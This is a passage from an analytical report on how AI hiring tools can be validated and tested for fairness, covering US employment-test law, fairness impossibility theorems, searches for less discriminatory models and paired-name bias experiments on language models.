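The Fifth Circuit accepted similar reasoning in *Bernard v. Gulf Oil Corp* (1989), a case about promotion to skilled crafts at a Texas oil refinery. Between 1971 and 1980, 97.7% of white workers and 66% of Black workers passed Gulf's tests, an impact ratio of 0.68. Gulf commissioned a study of five crafts but got usable results for only two. Test scores correlated 0.32 with job performance for boilermakers and 0.22 for pipefitters. The welders' performance ratings were too similar to show a relationship, and supervisors disagreed too much in their ratings of carpenters and instrument mechanics.

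The trial judge compared the most important abilities in each craft and found that those boilermakers and pipefitters needed were closely related to those needed in all the other crafts. He therefore treated the tests as valid for every craft, and the appeals court upheld this. The appeals court also refused to set a minimum correlation, although the workers had asked for one between 0.30 and 0.40. The trial judge also extended the evidence to an older set of tests that Gulf had never validated, because they measured similar skills.

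Gulf had analysed the abilities each job required, which the companies in *Albemarle* and *Atlas* had not done. But the ruling is less useful to employers now, because the court decided it before the 1991 amendment, when workers still had to prove that a test was not justified. The court also asked only whether the trial judge had clearly erred.

A developer could try a similar approach by testing how well a model performs components of hiring, such as checking licences or comparing past duties with those of a new job. A vendor could then combine the results for each job it serves. But the developer would have to show that the model performs each component just as well when given several in one instruction.

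### One prediction line for every group

A test can predict job performance well overall and still underrate a group. Psychologists check for this by testing for differential prediction. For each group of workers, they fit a regression line, the straight line that best predicts job performance from test scores. They then check whether one line would fit every group.

Suppose the warehouse does this with its code-matching test and rates accuracy on a 100-point scale:

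men's predicted accuracy = 30 + 0.4 × score

women's predicted accuracy = 34 + 0.4 × score

The slopes are equal, so an extra point on the test predicts the same gain in accuracy for both sexes. But the women's line starts four points higher, so a woman who scores 50 and a man who scores 60 both have a predicted accuracy of 54. If the warehouse sets a cutoff of 60 for everyone, it will reject some women who would do the job as well as men it accepts. If the slopes had differed, the size of the error would have changed with the score, and the test might have been nearly useless for ranking women even though it was useful for ranking men.

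When a study finds unfairness of this kind, the Uniform Guidelines let the employer replace the test or change how it uses the scores. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adding ten points to women's scores, so the warehouse would need a better test or a new rule for using the scores that applied to both sexes.

The analysis depends on a fair measure of performance and many workers from each group. If supervisors underrate women by four points, the two lines in the example will coincide and the test will appear fair. The agencies warn that a group whose scores span a much narrower range than other groups' scores can produce misleading evidence of unfairness. The range may be this narrow if the employer has hired only that group's highest scorers.

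A developer has no performance data before release, so it cannot draw either line. Using an employer's data would not fully solve this problem, because that employer's supervisors may have been biased.

### Professional standards for AI assessments

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the professional body for this field, publishes its own standards for hiring tests. Nancy Tippins described them to the EEOC in 2023 as the Society's representative. According to *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, the Society's 2018 Principles define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The Principles treat the three kinds of study in the Uniform Guidelines as sources of evidence for one overall judgment.

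A Society task force added five requirements for AI-based assessments. The content and scoring should be clearly related to the job. The scores should be fair, consistent when someone retakes the assessment, and accurate in predicting performance or another relevant outcome. Developers should document every step well enough for others to audit it. In 2023, the task force published more detailed recommendations on how to apply the Principles to these assessments.

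Tippins explained why some AI tools will struggle to meet these standards. A tool may use hundreds or thousands of features of an application, far too many for experts to check against a job analysis. Some tools score applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's "good" employees. Tippins objected that further evidence is needed to show that such scores predict job performance. Psychologists have also done little research on how to test complex algorithms for differential prediction.

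The Society recommends investigating the source of unequal pass rates, but it does not define fairness as equal rates. It also considers whether applicants have equitable conditions and an equal chance to show the abilities that matter. For example, an applicant with a slow internet connection may do worse on a timed game for reasons unrelated to the job. These standards all assume that someone has already chosen the job.

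### Studies of machine-scored applications and interviews

Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016 and concludes that machine learning can meet the basic standards for personnel selection. Researchers have used it to score written applications, interview answers and exercises. In one study, machine scores of teachers' applications predicted their performance and whether they left. In other studies, scores predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers, and the performance and turnover of warehouse workers.

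Campion puts the typical correlation with job performance at about 0.20 before corrections and 0.40 after, similar to cognitive tests. The uncorrected figure is safer to rely on, because Campion's comparison uses older, higher estimates for cognitive tests that Sackett and colleagues dispute. None of the studies found that machine scoring increased adverse impact, and some found a slight reduction. When researchers deliberately adjusted algorithms to reduce group differences, validity usually fell slightly. One study reduced group differences and increased validity by scoring applicants' descriptions of their past experience.

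Much of the other evidence concerns how closely machine scores agree with people. In one early study, machine scores correlated about 0.60 with human ratings, roughly as well as two people's ratings correlate with each other. This supports using a machine to save raters' time, but it is weak evidence that machine scores predict job performance. Suppose human ratings correlate 0.30 with performance and machine scores correlate 0.60 with the ratings. The correlation between machine scores and performance could mathematically be anything from −0.58 to 0.94. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but only a study of job performance can establish it. For personality, researchers have matched machine scores to people's questionnaire answers but have not shown that the scores predict performance.

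Campion also claims that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". This is wrong, because an algorithm that learns from biased ratings can reproduce the bias, and do so more consistently than the raters did. Greater consistency makes scores more reliable, but not necessarily fairer.

These studies mostly examine systems that score particular applications, questions or exercises for known jobs. They are encouraging evidence that software can extract useful information from applicants' writing, but a vendor cannot assume their results hold for a general-purpose model that it instructs in ordinary language. Campion sees more questions than answers about the effect of large language models on hiring, partly because applicants can now use them to write their responses. Evidence from applicants who wrote their own responses may not hold for those who didn't, and such a difference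 between settings can prevent an employer from relying on a study done elsewhere.

### Is a model enough like a test?

All of these methods assume that the employers sharing evidence use the same test. A general-purpose model's scores depend on the instruction the vendor writes, and may also depend on the model's version, its settings, and the software that extracts text from each résumé.

Suppose the vendor's résumé ranker gives nurses scores that correlate 0.30 with their later performance. The vendor then moves to a newer model, whose scores correlate 0.95 with the old ones. The new scores' correlation with performance will probably be close to 0.30, but it could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.58. If the old scores were useful because they counted recent ward experience, and the new model no longer counts it, the scores could lose much of their validity even though the rankings hardly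 changed.

Test publishers revise their products too, and the Guidelines set no fixed expiry date for validity studies. But Tippins warned that some AI systems can update whenever new data arrive. Their makers would then have to document the validity of every version, and an employer might compare applicants scored by different algorithms.

The vendor can make the ranker much more like a test by keeping the model version, instruction, settings and surrounding software constant, and by scoring every applicant for a job the same way. A study of nurses at several hospitals would then be evidence about one fixed tool. If enough hospitals did their own studies, researchers could pool them and estimate how much validity varied beyond what chance would explain. They would have to record each hospital's version and instruction, or they might mistake differences between tools for differences between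 workplaces.

The analogy then fits the vendor's finished ranker much better than the developer's model. The developer can still help by keeping old versions available and announcing changes in advance. If the developer withdraws a version the month after the vendor finishes a two-year study of nurses, hospitals will no longer be able to use the ranker for which the vendor has good evidence.

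## Formal results on guaranteeing fairness before the use is known

A vendor may need years to show that its ranker predicts good nursing, and the evidence covers only that ranker. A developer might therefore want to prove mathematically, before release, that anything people build on its model will treat groups fairly. Computer scientists have proved that several guarantees of this kind are impossible, but each proof depends on assumptions, and weaker guarantees are often still possible.

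### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the warehouse, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women would do the job well, perhaps because the warehouse recruited most of the men from competitors. These shares, 50% for men and 30% for women, are the base rates. The warehouse wants its screening tool to work equally well for both sexes, with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% for each. This means that 80% of the people selected would do the job well, and that the tool rejects 20% of the good applicants.

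| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Good applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Everyone selected | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 60 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

An unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to get through as an unsuitable woman. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula behind this:

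false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never selects anyone unsuitable. The warehouse could lower the men's false-positive rate to 8.6% and keep the precision at 80% only if the tool missed 66% of the suitable men. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule despite its equal precision and miss rates, because it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.60.

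*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Suppose 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants would do the job well. Suppose also that each score is an accurate probability, so that 70% of the men and 70% of the women who score 0.7 would do the job well. The average score in each group then equals its base rate, 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. If suitable applicants average x in both groups and unsuitable applicants average y, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for men and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 for women. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

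Carey and Wu trace this work to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica showed that its false-positive rates differed between groups. Other researchers found that its precision was the same across groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

The conflict is small when base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the false-positive rates in the example would be 20% and 18.5%. An employer can check whether its base rates are close and decide which kind of error matters most for a particular job. A developer can do neither before release, because base rates depend on who applies to each employer and on what counts as good work there.

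### One representation for every later task

Some researchers have tried to make data fair once, before anyone uses it. They turn each record into a representation, such as a summary or a list of numbers, from which nobody should be able to build an unfair rule. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee fair rules for every later task.

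A short proof shows that no useful representation can guarantee equal selection rates for every applicant pool. Any rule that accepts some people and rejects others must either accept some men and reject some women, or the reverse. If those men and women are an employer's only applicants, the rule selects everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. A representation could prevent this only by making all applicants look identical, which would make it useless.

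The imaginary employer is extreme, but one counterexample disproves a guarantee that covers every possible applicant pool. The proof doesn't show how large the gap would be at a typical employer. If the designer knows who will apply, they can build a representation that guarantees equal selection rates.

Equal error rates are harder to guarantee, even when the designer knows the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a hospital both as nurses and as records clerks. Fifty of each sex would be good nurses, but 60 men and 40 women would be good clerks. A representation that allows perfect choices for both jobs must let its user select exactly those 60 men and 40 women. The user could then apply the same rule to hire nurses. Because the men and women are equally likely to be good nurses, a rule with equal error rates would select the same share of each. This rule selects 60% of the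 men and 40% of the women, so its error rates for nursing must differ by sex.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any two jobs that suit different people, unless men and women are equally likely to succeed in both. The theorem assumes that the representation allows perfect accuracy and that the guarantee must cover every rule someone might build from it, even maliciously. A developer could offer a weaker guarantee, that the representation makes a fair and accurate rule possible, but would then depend on the vendor to choose that rule.

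Removing a suspicious piece of information, such as career gaps, could make one vendor's tool fairer and another's less fair, depending on what other information each tool uses. In the same paper's 12-person example, adding one feature to a set of data raised the unfairness of the most accurate rule from 0 to 1/3. Adding the same feature to a different set lowered it from 1/6 to 0.

### Small changes in who applies

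A fairness guarantee can hold approximately if the applicants change only a little. Suppose a developer tests a fixed screening rule on a pool of résumés, and it selects 50% of the men and 48% of the women. If an employer's pool is the same except that 5% of the men and 5% of the women have been replaced, each selection rate can change by at most five percentage points. In the worst case, the rule selects 55% of the employer's male applicants and 43% of the female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78.

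In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived more general limits of this kind. They covered both equal selection rates and equal error rates, and considered changes in who applies and in base rates.

These limits are less useful to a selective employer. If the rule selects only 5% of men and 4.8% of women, replacing 5% of the women could in principle leave no women selected. Someone must also measure how much the employer's applicants differ from the developer's test résumés. The developer can't do this before release, but it could publish the résumés so that each employer can.

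### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

A fairness guarantee for each step of a hiring process does not carry over to the whole. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, credit Dwork and Ilvento (2019) with making this point most explicitly. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind most chatbots.)

For example, a hospital might give every applicant a résumé score and a writing test, and require them to pass both. Half of the men and half of the women pass each one. If the same men pass both, but women's results on the two are unrelated, 50% of men and 25% of women pass overall. The separate pass rates don't determine how many people pass both, so the impact ratio can be 1.0 for each part and 0.5 for the whole.

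The hospital could find the problem by calculating the writing test's pass rates only among people who had passed the résumé score. These would be 100% for men and 50% for women. If both sexes pass each step at the same rate among those who reach it, their overall rates will also be equal. But only someone who can see the whole process can check this, and a model's developer usually supplies only one part of it.

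### Is a fair language model impossible?

Anthis and colleagues make arguments about how companies build LLMs and how people use them. Despite their paper's title, they do not prove a new theorem, and they acknowledge that they did not develop their analysis mathematically. The theorems they cite come from others, including Lechner and colleagues.

One argument is that an LLM cannot be unaware of sex, race or national origin, because its training text is full of them. If a story describes a woman who finds it easy to travel in South America because she grew up in Portugal, removing "Portugal" would remove the explanation. LLMs can also infer personal characteristics from what people write online. The argument is convincing, but unawareness is a weak kind of fairness, since a tool that isn't given an applicant's sex can still penalize career gaps.

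Anthis and colleagues also argue that different uses require different treatment of the same information. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy. If a developer removed every characteristic that might be sensitive in some use, little useful information would remain. This is a good argument against making one permanent correction to the model, but it applies less to a vendor, which can change its instruction or remove details from résumés for one job without affecting medical uses.

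Their claim that developers cannot correct a model separately for each use depends on the methods available in 2024, so better methods could weaken it. They acknowledge this, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy each definition of fairness. Their argument about chatbots that use websites' content without sending visitors to those sites has little bearing on hiring.

Narrower guarantees remain possible. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several definitions of fairness on unknown tasks. These are exact only when base rates are equal. But Lechner and colleagues point out that most, if not all, such positive results assume the designer knows the population on which someone will later judge fairness. That assumption is much more reasonable for a vendor serving hospitals than for the developer of a general-purpose model.

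A vendor can keep some guarantees regardless of who applies. If it deletes names before scoring, the name field cannot affect anyone's score at any employer. This doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because the rest of the résumé may still differ between groups.

Raman and colleagues want developers to study how their design decisions affect fairness later, but decline to prescribe fair outcomes. Anthis and colleagues similarly call for tests tied to particular uses and for developers to share information about how people use their models. They therefore disagree less with people who want to test models than the word "impossibility" suggests.

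### Equally accurate models with different effects

Accuracy and equal selection rates conflict less often than the impossibility results might suggest. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally accurate model with less disparate impact. An employer can lose a lawsuit by refusing such an alternative.

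This is because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and five of each would be good at it. One model wrongly selects two men and wrongly rejects two women, so it selects seven men and three women. Another wrongly selects one man and one woman and wrongly rejects one man and one woman, so it selects five men and five women. Both models are 80% accurate, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.43 and the second has an impact ratio of 1.0.

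A perfectly accurate model makes no mistakes to redistribute. In theory, no other model would be as accurate as one trained on unlimited data. Black and colleagues note that models used for hiring and lending are usually far from both perfect accuracy and unlimited data.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model has to be before equal selection rates must cost something. They measure usefulness as the share of good applicants selected minus the share of unsuitable ones selected, with a weight for how much the second kind of error matters. With equal weights, the warehouse's tool scores 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. A perfect tool scores 1, but selects 500 men and 300 women. The cheapest way to equalise the numbers is to add 200 of the 1,200 unsuitable applicants, all women, which lowers the score to 0.83. The general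 formula gives the same answer:

1 − min(men ÷ good applicants, women ÷ unsuitable applicants) × difference in base rates
= 1 − min(1,000 ÷ 800, 1,000 ÷ 1,200) × 0.20 = 0.83

Any tool that scores 0.83 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and selects men and women at the same rate. An employer whose tool scores 0.67 can't argue that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem assumes complete knowledge of who would do well and allows the alternative to use an applicant's sex. A real alternative would have to find a similar pattern from résumés, without the separate cutoffs for men and women that Title VII forbids.

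### Limits on the search

A better model can be hard to find even when we know it exists. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The proof relates the task to choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target, because accepting or rejecting each type of applicant changes the gap between groups by a certain amount. However, a company with full information can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap, so the difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

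A more practical problem is how to recognise an alternative. Suppose a plaintiff has the employer's old data, which show who performed well, and a list of its later applicants. The plaintiff could propose a rule that selects exactly the good workers in the old data and everyone on the new list. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and produce no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless for hiring. Laufer and colleagues conclude that an alternative must be reasonably likely to perform well on future applicants, which measurements on existing data cannot establish by themselves.

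They also tested a simple search. Using census data, they trained 100 versions of a model that predicts who earns over $50,000, each on a different random sample, and chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on separate data. On new data, its gap was about one percentage point smaller than the average version's, and the model was slightly more useful. On a much smaller credit dataset, they found no significant reduction. Even with the census data, the chosen version had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data in only 37% of trials, so a company that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves fairer.

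In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a more thorough search for linear models, which add up weighted facts about each person. The search either finds a less discriminatory model whose error rates are no worse than the lender's, within any tolerance the searcher allows, or certifies that no such linear model exists for that data. They ran 18 audits on three datasets and found an alternative every time. The improvement held on new data in 15 of them.

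In one of these audits, a lender's model wrongly rejected people with short credit histories more often than others, and the alternative cut the gap from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. When Gillis and colleagues repeated the audit with a lower repayment rate, the best alternative cut the gap only to 9.5 points. An alternative that works well for one population may therefore help much less for another.

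A company searching for a less discriminatory model also needs to know when it can stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that compares the cost of training one more model with the most that model is likely to reduce the disparity. In the paper's experiments on credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point. A company can use the rule to certify that more retraining is unlikely to help, but not to rule out improvement from different data or a different kind of model.

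Lenders already do such searches, with little guidance from regulators. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

These searches used models that are cheap to retrain. Few developers could afford to train a general-purpose model 60 times, but a vendor could easily try 60 instructions and compare the results. If it drew the instructions at random from a fixed list, it might also be able to use the stopping rule. The vendor would still need data on which applicants did the job well, so the search makes most sense after the vendor has chosen a job.

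### One model behind many employers

All of these results concern one decision at a time, but people usually apply for several jobs. Suppose each of ten employers selects 60% of men and 54% of women, an impact ratio of 0.90. If their decisions are independent, about 0.01% of men and 0.04% of women who apply to all ten will be rejected by every one. If all ten use the same model with the same instruction and cutoff, 40% of men and 46% of women will be rejected by every one, though each employer's ratio is still 0.90.

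*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and proposes that it will increase as companies share components such as data or models. Two vendors that build on the same general-purpose model share a component even if they write different instructions. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that such models could make errors more uniform across employers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers who share one ranking of candidates can make worse hires overall than if each used its own, even if the shared ranking is more accurate than any of theirs. Once one employer has hired the top candidate, the next learns nothing new from the same list, whereas a separate ranking might correct some of that list's mistakes.

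In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated rejection of the same people in about 4 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for every one, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The employers mostly used different pymetrics models, but the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days.

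Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a wider range of plausible jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The shared vendor accounts for only part of the excess over chance. Some applicants may be weaker candidates for most jobs, and employers deciding separately would often reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed much of the reason for employers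 to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the vendor's effect.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection, that what matters is who ends up with a job. If every employer wants the same few people, those people will turn down most of their offers, and the employers will have to consider others. Using many different models might also only change who is left without work. The objection is reasonable when employers go down a ranked list until they fill their vacancies, but it doesn't apply to someone who falls below a fixed cutoff that every employer uses.

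A developer could investigate some of this before release by writing instructions for many kinds of employer, scoring the same résumés with each set, and counting how many people fall below every employer's cutoff. If that number is much higher than expected from the employers' separate rejection rates, the developer has found a risk that no single employer could see in its own records. The developer would have to make up the cutoffs, but it could try several and report how the number changes.

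## Experiments that change only a person's group in the prompt

In a paired-prompt test, researchers give a model two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outputs. For example, a developer can check whether its model scores a résumé differently when the applicant's name changes from Daniel to Emma. The test requires no real applicants or job performance data, so a developer can easily run it on an unreleased model. However, a developer can't prove before release that every tool built on its model will be fair.

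### From posted résumés to prompts

The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively white names and others under distinctively Black ones. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), résumés with Black names got callbacks about 6.5% of the time, and the rate for white names was about 3.2 percentage points higher. In a later experiment with 83,000 applications, the callback gap within employers was 1.6 points.

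Because the experimenters chose the names, differences in qualifications can't explain these gaps. Each gap estimates the causal effect of the name on the employer's decision. Researchers can make a stricter comparison with models by sending the same résumé under two names in separate conversations, whereas an employer that received both versions would probably notice.

Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, identical except for a white or Black name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave most pairs the same answer twice. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one:

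gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

A gap of a given number of percentage points between two groups' success rates lowers the impact ratio most when few applicants succeed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a 3.2-point gap in callback rates gave an impact ratio of about 0.67.

### The effect of a name and the effect on a group

A tool can pass a paired-prompt test and fail an adverse-impact test, or the reverse, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for nursing jobs at the hospital, and its résumé ranker penalizes career gaps but ignores names. The hospital interviews 40% of the applicants without a gap and 10% of those with one.

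| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 90 apply, 36 selected | 60 apply, 24 selected |
| Career gap | 10 apply, 1 selected | 40 apply, 4 selected |
| Selection rate | 37% | 28% |

The impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the paired-prompt test shows no difference, because the researcher changes only the name on the résumé, from Daniel to Emma, and both versions have the same career gap.

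Suppose a different ranker ignores career gaps but gives lower scores to résumés with women's names. The women who apply have more experience than the men, and the hospital would select 50% of them if their résumés carried men's names. With their own names, it selects 40%, the same as the men's rate. The impact ratio is 1.0, even though one in ten of the women who apply misses an interview because of her name.

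The second ranker may be the greater legal risk. Chien and colleagues explain that disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination, can cover algorithms that treat people differently based on a protected characteristic or a proxy for it. Equal selection rates might not protect the hospital from a claim by a woman who could show that her name had lowered her score.

### Early experiments on language models

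In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to 70 kinds of decision, including hiring and credit. A language model wrote the scenarios, each about a paragraph long. The researchers stated the person's race and sex in some versions and implied them with names and pronouns in others. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that the study found favouritism towards women and minorities. An instruction not to let demographic characteristics influence the decision reduced the differences.

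This breadth suits a developer that doesn't know how customers will use its model. But the results cover only 70 types of short prompts, and a vendor's instruction may not resemble any of them.

Other early studies differed on which groups the models favoured. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied résumé retrieval, in which software ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three models Wilson and Caliskan tested favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) asked models to assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences in favour of women and minorities. The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of model on different tasks.

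### Newer models

The direction of the gap also differs between older and newer models. The table shows five of the models that Gao and colleagues tested. A positive figure means the model favoured white or male applicants, and a negative figure means it favoured Black or female applicants.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
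| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.0 points, and the largest in favour of women was 5.8. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers caused the reversal through post-training, the stage in which they shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it and included only one model from before 2024. All 14 models received the same instruction, and a different instruction might have produced a different pattern.

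### Adding the details of a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that adding details about the employer to a prompt can widen a model's racial gap. They gave models real IT résumés with the names changed and instructed them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four openly available models had racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants.

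Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the same details. When the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, the gaps disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps came back. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Every gap favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference.

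Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or sex.

For a developer, this is the most troubling result of these experiments. A vendor will naturally tell the model which company is hiring and how selective to be, and a model that shows no gap without those details may show one once the vendor adds them. The experiment was only partly realistic, since it covered one occupation and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. It shows that context can create a gap, but it doesn't measure how large the gap would be in a particular hospital's tool.

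Karvonen and Marks also tried to repair the model by changing its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They recorded this activity while the model processed text about people from two groups, then subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction associated with race or sex. As the model processed each new résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps between groups to below 2.5 points in every case. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for one model and 3.7 for another. A developer has the access needed to make this repair, but it would not remove a penalty for career gaps.

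### Scores, rankings, salaries and summaries

A model can also seem fair on one task and biased on another. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, in versions for two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. However, most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. A developer that tested only interview decisions could therefore miss a gap in salary estimates.

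*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes contrived choices between names in which every model leaned towards women's names and stereotypically white ones. The preference for white names is the opposite of what many recent hiring tests found.

Summaries are harder to assess because they contain no decision. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, had small models summarise the résumés of 250 invented social workers, each under four names. They scored each summary by how much it overlapped with a reference summary, and the average scores for the four racial groups were within 0.02 of each other. They then asked another model to play a hiring manager who saw only the summaries. With one summariser, Llama-2-7B, the interview rate was about five percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black or Hispanic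 applicants. The gap shrank when the summariser did not see the names, so most of it came from the summaries. A real recruiter might react differently, but the quality scores clearly did not capture a difference that could affect a decision.

An earlier experiment on charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five current models applications under 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes/no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

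In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher than white applicants', and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 points lower. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity experiment. But Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applicants as equal, which the earlier experiment had not, so forcing models to choose may have caused part of the original reversal.

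The order in which applicants were listed had an effect at least comparable to that of any group. Applicants listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. A vendor that always lists applicants alphabetically would therefore give some of them a small advantage unrelated to nursing.

These small gaps are compatible with the large ones Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, and in most runs they turned off the models' reasoning. Both experiments suggest that leading models treat names nearly equally under simple conditions, but only Karvonen and Marks added details of a real employer.

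### What a name signals

A name can suggest class, age or immigration as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that impressions of social status closely followed impressions of race for the names in its own test. A lower score for a Black-sounding name might therefore be a reaction to class. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names and matching them for status, but they can't eliminate it.

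The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know why a model reacts to a name, but it matters less to an employer, because real applicants have names with the same associations. If a model marks down applicants whose names suggest poverty, and more Black applicants have such names, Black applicants still lose interviews for a reason unrelated to the work.

Signals other than names have different weaknesses. Karvonen and Marks removed names and instead listed membership of a college's alumni network, comparing historically Black colleges with mostly white ones. Gaps appeared again, but the models may also have been reacting to the colleges' prestige. Their internal repair, built from other text about race, reduced these gaps too, which is good evidence that the models were reacting at least partly to race.

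The versions in Keita and colleagues' main experiment differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names, so a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of changing only a name.

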